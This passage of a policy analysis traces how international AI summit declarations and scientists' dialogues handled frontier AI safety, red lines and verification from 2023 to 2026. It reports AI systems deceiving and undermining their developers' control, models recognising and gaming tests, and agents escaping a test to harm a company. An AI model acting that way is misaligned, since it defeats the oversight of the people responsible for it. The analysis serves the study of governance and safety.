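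| Paris | Venice proposals appear, or some delegation fights for them | The ideas appear if people from the same circle hold the pen | French themes replace British ones |

The explanation that the dialogues influenced the summit texts has the least support. Negotiators moved the Bletchley draft away from the scientists' view, China did not sign at Seoul, and none of the Venice proposals appeared in the Paris text. Only the phrase about human approval in the Seoul text partly supports it.

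The common-source account explains the wording at Seoul well, because British officials had used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" before the scientists met in Beijing. It also explains why similar ideas later appeared in the EU's code of practice, which Bengio helped to draft. But on its own, it cannot explain the Paris statement. The papers had more readers than ever in February 2025, so something else must have kept their contents out of the statement.

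The host account fits all three summits. Britain stated its aims in advance in its published objectives, and France did so in its five tracks. Both texts followed those aims, so for these two summits the account doesn't depend on inferring what the host wanted from the text itself. It doesn't explain the choice of words, but shared sources explain much of that.

It also leaves open where the British priorities came from. The scientists who advised the government or signed public warnings earlier in 2023 may well have helped convince it that frontier AI deserved a summit. Some of them later joined the dialogues, but any such influence came before the dialogues began.

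### New Delhi as a second test

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Its declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It also does not mention frontier AI, the earlier summits or the scientific report, whose second edition had come out that month. This makes it less likely that Paris was just an exception under an unusually sceptical host.

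The passage closest to the scientists' concerns is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, governments noted that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and recognised the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary industry-led measures, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation". They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and best practices. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration as a whole. On the uptake scale, the passage could earn a 1 for testing, while the dangers behind the red lines get a 0. The scientific assessment, which still scored 3 in Paris, falls to 0. The declaration refers to an international network of scientific institutions, but the network's purpose is to speed up the use of AI in research.

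As in Paris, the host had settled the subject early. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated nine days before the date in the preamble, already contains the final wording of the security passage. The declaration follows India's seven themes, such as access to AI resources, skills and energy efficiency. The companies' promises at Seoul had concerned thresholds for severe risk, but the first of the new voluntary commitments in New Delhi concerns evidence about how people use AI and how it affects jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

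India's omission is more informative than France's because the host government's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was interested in the ideas. He praised thresholds and "if-then" commitments in a non-binding foreword to the scientific report, but his government still left them out of its declaration, so a minister's interest in an idea is evidently not enough to get it into a summit text.

TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) reported 86 signatory countries on 21 February, and the ministry's list now has 90, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The list includes the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. A text that all of them can accept will usually have little substance, so the size of the group is a partial alternative to the explanation that the host shaped the text. But China, the United States and 26 other countries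 had agreed to mention "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley, and none of the 90 is known to have asked for that word in New Delhi.

The American signature gives some support to the objection about the change of administration. President Trump's government refused to sign the Paris statement but signed this one, which contains even less on safety and refers to "national sovereignty" and industry-led measures. India may have chosen such wording partly to win American support. It is impossible to say how much the missing safety language mattered, because the two texts differ in many other ways, including the title that Washington reportedly disliked in Paris.

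Britain's signature on the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with its explanation for refusing the Paris statement. It refused partly because the Paris text did not deal sufficiently with national security, and RUSI suggested that this could mean Britain was willing to defend the Bletchley legacy. But the New Delhi declaration does not mention national security. A wish to stay close to Washington explains both decisions more simply.

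### What participants and officials have said

Participants have made both large and modest claims about the dialogues' influence. Ya-Qin Zhang made one of the larger ones, saying that governments had drawn on the dialogue statements. The ITU, a UN agency, calls unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts "essential forums" for candid technical discussion. Neither Zhang nor the ITU identifies a clause that a government changed as a result.

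Velasco and colleagues are better placed than most to judge, because their group included dialogue signatories and a summit negotiator, and people who had organised the earlier summits attended their workshop. They attributed the early achievements to the summits' format, regular schedule and ability to get firm commitments from governments and companies. This explanation is closer to the host account than to the influence account, although they had little reason to dwell on outside influences in a memo meant to improve the summits.

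At a side event in New Delhi, according to the Digital Watch Observatory, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI safety to the rules on how far other aircraft must stay behind an Airbus A380. Regulators could set those rules only after long research into the turbulence the plane leaves. If scientific advice on AI takes as long to become policy, the sixteen months between Ditchley and Paris were too short a time to judge its influence. But the comparison holds only if officials want the advice, as aviation regulators did. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, told the same session that "occasionally we should actually pause" to test and audit AI systems. The governments at the summit included nothing so direct in their declaration.

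## The scientists' safety agenda after Paris

The Paris statement left the scientists without a summit text to build on, so they took their proposals elsewhere. In Singapore they agreed on which safety research matters most. In Shanghai, and then in a public appeal at the UN, they asked states to adopt prohibitions. Some also work through the UN's meetings and scientific panel, which involve most countries but depend on their agreement.

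### From a Paris side event to a Shanghai conference

Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event in Paris. It had no clear government backing at the time, but in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official at China's National Development and Reform Commission, said that its founders had acted "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo was speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in a session the association had organised. It was the first time a main session of the conference had dealt explicitly with AI safety.

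At that session, the association released an updated set of voluntary promises by Chinese companies. Five more firms, including Vivo and ZTE, had joined the original 17. The companies promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields", but the text doesn't define those risks. The Seoul commitments are more demanding because companies there agreed to set thresholds and explain them.

### Research that rivals can share

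Singapore's government invited AI researchers to a conference in April 2025, ten weeks after the Paris summit, which produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A second conference followed in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Eight of the 14 steering committee members, including all four Ditchley convenors, had signed at least one dialogue statement.

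The agenda's main idea is that rivals have "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information they can share with little disadvantage to themselves. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, because a crash is bad for both. AI developers could share tests for dangerous abilities in the same way. A Chinese laboratory that borrows an American test for deception doesn't get a better model from it, and both countries benefit if the test reveals that a model is dangerous.

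The Venice group had asked governments in 2024 to keep safety apart from strategic competition. That request is hard to act on without knowing which topics count as safety, and the researchers in Singapore have begun to list them. Some of their priorities are quite specific:

- **Models that anyone can download.** On common benchmarks, these are three to 12 months behind the best closed models. The researchers want methods that make a model lose dangerous knowledge permanently, and tests in which someone tries to train the knowledge back in.
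- **Models that recognise tests.** The researchers want evaluations that still work on a model that can tell when people are testing it.
- **AI systems that supervise other AI systems.** Developers increasingly use them for internal safety checks, and people need some way to verify that the supervisor is itself trustworthy.

The 2026 edition also adds a section on societal resilience, which covers monitoring, faster repair of vulnerable software and incident response. Casper and Mindermann explain that the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

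The researchers treat red lines as a research problem in this agenda. One priority is to define "clear, operationalizable red lines" for abilities that undermine human control, so that a tester can tell whether a model has crossed one. The researchers do not ask any government to forbid crossing these lines. They describe the document as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", and exclude AI policy research from its scope.

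That restriction makes the agenda easy for governments to accept. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's technology ministry contributed as individuals, as did people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank. The list of contributors includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, but nobody from an American government agency.

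*Strengthening global AI safety*, Singapore's official perspective on the first edition, describes what the country has done besides hosting, including guides to AI governance for Southeast Asian countries and an exercise in which experts from the region tested models in their own languages. But no government accepted a duty in Singapore, and a research list does not oblige companies to use the findings. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. More research would do little about sexual abuse images made with AI, where they think the science is already fairly mature and the main obstacles are standards and adoption.

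### Deception and "verifiable" red lines

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. IDAIS lists 32 signatories, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic, two people from CAICT and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. Geoffrey Hinton also attended, apparently on his first visit to China, although he had signed the Beijing statement the year before.

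The signatories' main claim was that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts at safety and control. They supported it with several examples and case studies. At Seoul, ministers had written of a possible "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, but the scientists now said that some systems had both. The scientists' earlier statements had mostly described such dangers as future ones.

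How worrying this is depends partly on where the behaviour occurs. A laboratory demonstration can show that a model will deceive people in a situation testers built for the purpose, but it gives little idea of how often the model would do so in ordinary use. The attack on Hugging Face a year later was stronger evidence in one respect, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and harmed a real company.

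The Shanghai group made three requests. Developers should be required to provide assurance that their systems are safe, through thorough evaluations, adversarial testing, and monitoring before and after release. States should agree on global, verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers don't have to add safety afterwards.

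The new red lines concern behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system must never take. Several of the Beijing lines also covered abilities. Companies and governments should find a purely behavioural rule easier to accept, because a developer could keep a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack but always refuses to.

Behaviour is harder to verify, though, and the group's own evidence on deception shows why. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests it would misbehave about once instead of ten times, so testers would estimate the rate at 0.1%. Verifying a behavioural red line therefore requires tests that models cannot recognise, or monitoring of their behaviour in actual use. Both are research problems on the Singapore list.

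In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how outsiders can check a model without seeing its weights or a company's trade secrets. Dong also warns that it would be naive to expect verification to take the politics out of AI, since people must still decide where to set the red lines and which test data to use.

### The response in China

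As in Beijing the year before, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Hinton also met with Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, and with a vice-minister of science and technology. The official accounts of these two meetings mention safety in general terms but do not identify the risks discussed.

Within days, the World AI Conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and emergency response. These resemble the scientists' earlier requests, but the plan came out too soon after the dialogue for the Shanghai statement to have prompted them. Concordia AI doubts the plan's practical effect because the conference issued it, not the central government,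 and no public body is responsible for carrying it out. Concordia's summary of the safety provisions does not mention red lines.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory went further and published a risk framework with Concordia AI. The framework has two levels, red lines and early-warning indicators, as the scientists had proposed in Venice. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Researchers then tested 18 leading models against it. The laboratory had co-hosted the dialogue and Concordia's founder had signed the statement, so participants were applying their own ideas.

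A year later, at the July 2026 conference, President Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* describes this as his first known mention of the risk, but cautions against assuming that he meant what safety researchers mean. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal seems to use human control in a wider sense that includes preserving human judgement and power. A government can worry about people becoming dependent on AI without believing that a model might resist being shut down.

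### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025 a much larger group took the demand for prohibitions to the UN with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its more than 200 signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" and warned that meaningful human control would become harder to exert in the coming years.

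The Call covers bans on AI behaviour, such as a system copying itself without human intervention, and bans on uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or launching nuclear weapons. Bans on behaviour mostly constrain developers, while bans on uses constrain governments and their armed forces. The five Beijing red lines were mainly about what systems do or enable. Adding bans on uses could attract people who care about human rights or nuclear war, but it also meant asking states to restrict themselves.

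Jackson (2025) reports in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* that the signatories suggested several steps without insisting on any. Countries could draft the red lines, scientists could publish standards for verifying them, global forums could endorse them by 2026, and governments could eventually negotiate a binding treaty. This timetable was very short, given how little ministers had done about severe-risk thresholds between Seoul and Paris.

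Supporters soon had to decide which red lines to draw. Speakers at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI governance, included an adviser at the EU's AI Office, the UN's envoy for digital technology and a policy executive from Anthropic (The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report*). Participants discussed areas including the manipulation of children, autonomous weapons, AI control of critical infrastructure, and justice. In The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the organisers note that the specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants". Each area attracts new supporters but also gives some governments a reason to object, as military powers would over autonomous weapons.

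UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave red lines their most prominent official support in July 2026, when he named them as one of four priorities for AI, alongside safety, capacity and transparency (IISD). He can propose a prohibition to member states but cannot accept one on their behalf. The New Delhi declaration, which governments had agreed five months earlier, contains no red lines.

### London, April 2026

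The fifth dialogue took place as planned, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and all four founders attended. The English and Chinese texts are in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

This time the scientists focused on people who might use AI to attack others. They forecast that "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. In two years, AI systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, but as of mid-2025 they could help non-experts with only some of the practical steps.

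Casper and Mindermann report that scientists similarly expected the most advanced hacking abilities to spread within months, partly through open models. This only weakly confirms the forecast, since the London convenors also sat on the Singapore steering committee.

The scientists asked states to recognise the common threat and commit to preventing it, and gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination. Their most demanding proposal concerned the release of models that are good at hacking. For one such model, it would work roughly as follows:

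1. Governments and developers agree in advance on a threshold of cyber ability.
2. A new model reaches the threshold in the developer's own tests, so it has to go through further testing before release.
3. If the results are worrying, the developer delays general release. Checked defenders, such as the engineers who maintain important software, get early access and use the model to find and repair weaknesses.
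4. The developer then releases the model more widely, but verifies the identity of people who want its most dangerous abilities and watches for misuse.

The scientists wanted a "legal compact" to establish these thresholds because they no longer thought voluntary commitments were enough. They didn't say whether they meant a treaty, national laws or contracts between governments and companies.

Such a delay is much narrower than the six-month halt in training that Bengio, Russell and others requested in March 2023. It applies only to a model that has reached the threshold, and the developer can keep training models. A single government could also require it by law, without the international coordination that Anthropic and OpenAI have made a condition of any pause.

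The benefit of waiting depends on what other developers do. If open models are only three to 12 months behind, defenders have roughly that long before anyone can download a model with a similar ability, unless developers of open models wait as well. The scientists recognised that delay matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

For biology, the scientists asked developers of open models to filter dangerous information out of the training data. If a model never learned how to enhance a pathogen, an attacker can't get that knowledge by removing its refusals. An attacker might still train the model on this information afterwards, so the scientists also wanted governments to protect the most worrying pathogen datasets. They called filtering a temporary way to slow the spread of these abilities while better safeguards are developed. Developers can still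 publish filtered models, so this approach avoids much of the dispute over open models that Bengio and Fu Ying had in Paris.

The other biological measures extend beyond AI companies. The scientists asked governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and to test whether models help experts as well as novices. They also wanted tiered oversight, like the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and early access for authorities to the riskiest models. Andrew Yao, one of the dialogue's founders, also signed NTI's *Statement on biosecurity risks* alongside specialists in biosecurity and infectious disease. The specialists' support matters because most core participants in the dialogues are computer scientists.

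Focusing on malicious outsiders has a serious weakness, because pre-release checks and customer identity checks would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack three months later, which came mainly from an unreleased prototype in OpenAI's own tests. The scientists did mention loss of control in London, but as one of the broader future risks.

No government has announced that it adopted the London proposals. The closest official wording came from the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, where the chair warned that advances in frontier AI pose potential threats to critical infrastructure (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). The scientists had made the same point in April, but by July any government could have reached that conclusion by observing what the newest models could do.

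### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. The EU's representative called it the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members (EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives figures of more than 4,200 people and 170 countries. By either count, far more governments took part than at Bletchley.

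Under the General Assembly resolution that created the meeting, governments and others discuss international cooperation and share what they have learned (United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*), but they do not negotiate rules. Shortly before the meeting opened, Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio, said that no country could deal with AI alone and that the UN was the body that could. She then asked, "will its Member States move?" (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)).

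Some outsiders had wanted a more definite result. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed six outcomes over the first two meetings, starting with a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. Such a framework would have revived something close to the task the ministers left unfinished after Seoul. The co-chairs' summary, as CADE describes it, stresses the gap between countries with and without AI, investment in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children. CADE's account mentions neither frontier evaluations nor red lines. Like the Chair's Summary at Bletchley, the co-chairs' summary carries less weight than a declaration.

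These priorities probably reflect what most governments want, since they put capacity-building first in the consultations before the meeting. A country without the staff or computers to test a frontier model has good reason to ask for those before it discusses thresholds. The scientists could also argue for capacity-building, since a country that can evaluate models depends less on what developers tell it.

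Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part only at working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office. That limits what the UN can do about companies under American jurisdiction, no matter how many other countries attend.

At least one of the co-chairs saw the danger differently from the scientists in Shanghai. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, described AI as a tool that could do harm "in the bad hands" (United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*). This fits the London statement on criminals and terrorists fairly well, but not the evidence on deception, where the concern is a system that acts against the people in charge of it.

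The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. By then it should be clear whether the London forecast about cyberattacks was right.

### How the demands changed

The scientists have dropped or softened some of their early demands and made others more precise. The London statement is the best comparison because it is the most recent and sets out its measures in detail.

| Subject | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
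|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Loss of control and misuse | Deception by existing systems (Shanghai); attacks by non-state actors (London) |
| Red lines | Five prohibitions on abilities and behaviour | Verifiable limits on behaviour (Shanghai); thresholds for testing and delay (London) |
| Proof of safety | Developers satisfy regulators, later with a safety case | Required evaluations and monitoring (Shanghai); early access for authorities (London) |
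| Money for safety | A third of AI research budgets | Public funding with no fixed share (London) |
| Registration, shutdown of every copy, conditions on market access | Proposed | Absent from the London statement |
| Open models | Registration of copies and derivatives | Filtered training data and delayed release (London) |
| Defence of society | National authorities and contingency plans | Stronger infrastructure, DNA screening and medical defences (London) |

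The demands missing from London are among those that no summit text had adopted. The scientists may have left them out because they were writing about attacks they expected within a year, and a system of market access conditions would take far longer to build. This is a simpler explanation than that they had given the demands up as hopeless. Shanghai's call for an international body, only nine months earlier, suggests that the group was still interested in larger institutions.

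Most of the London measures are easier for a government to adopt, because it can strengthen its hospitals' computer systems or build a team to test models without letting in foreign inspectors. The focus on non-state actors also makes agreement easier. It is narrower than the Beijing red line on weapons and closer to what the ministers wrote at Seoul, and the United States and China can both oppose terrorists without accusing each other. As a result, however, the statement offers little on what states might do with the same abilities.

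Discussion of emergency planning, the main subject at Venice, has continued mostly in workshops and side events. Concordia AI and groups from Tsinghua, Oxford and Carnegie held an event on early warning and crisis coordination alongside the 2025 Shanghai conference. At a side event in New Delhi in February 2026, participants discussed incident reporting and an international incident-response centre, according to the Digital Watch Observatory. Part of this subject has since moved into official talks through the American and Chinese plan for an incident channel.
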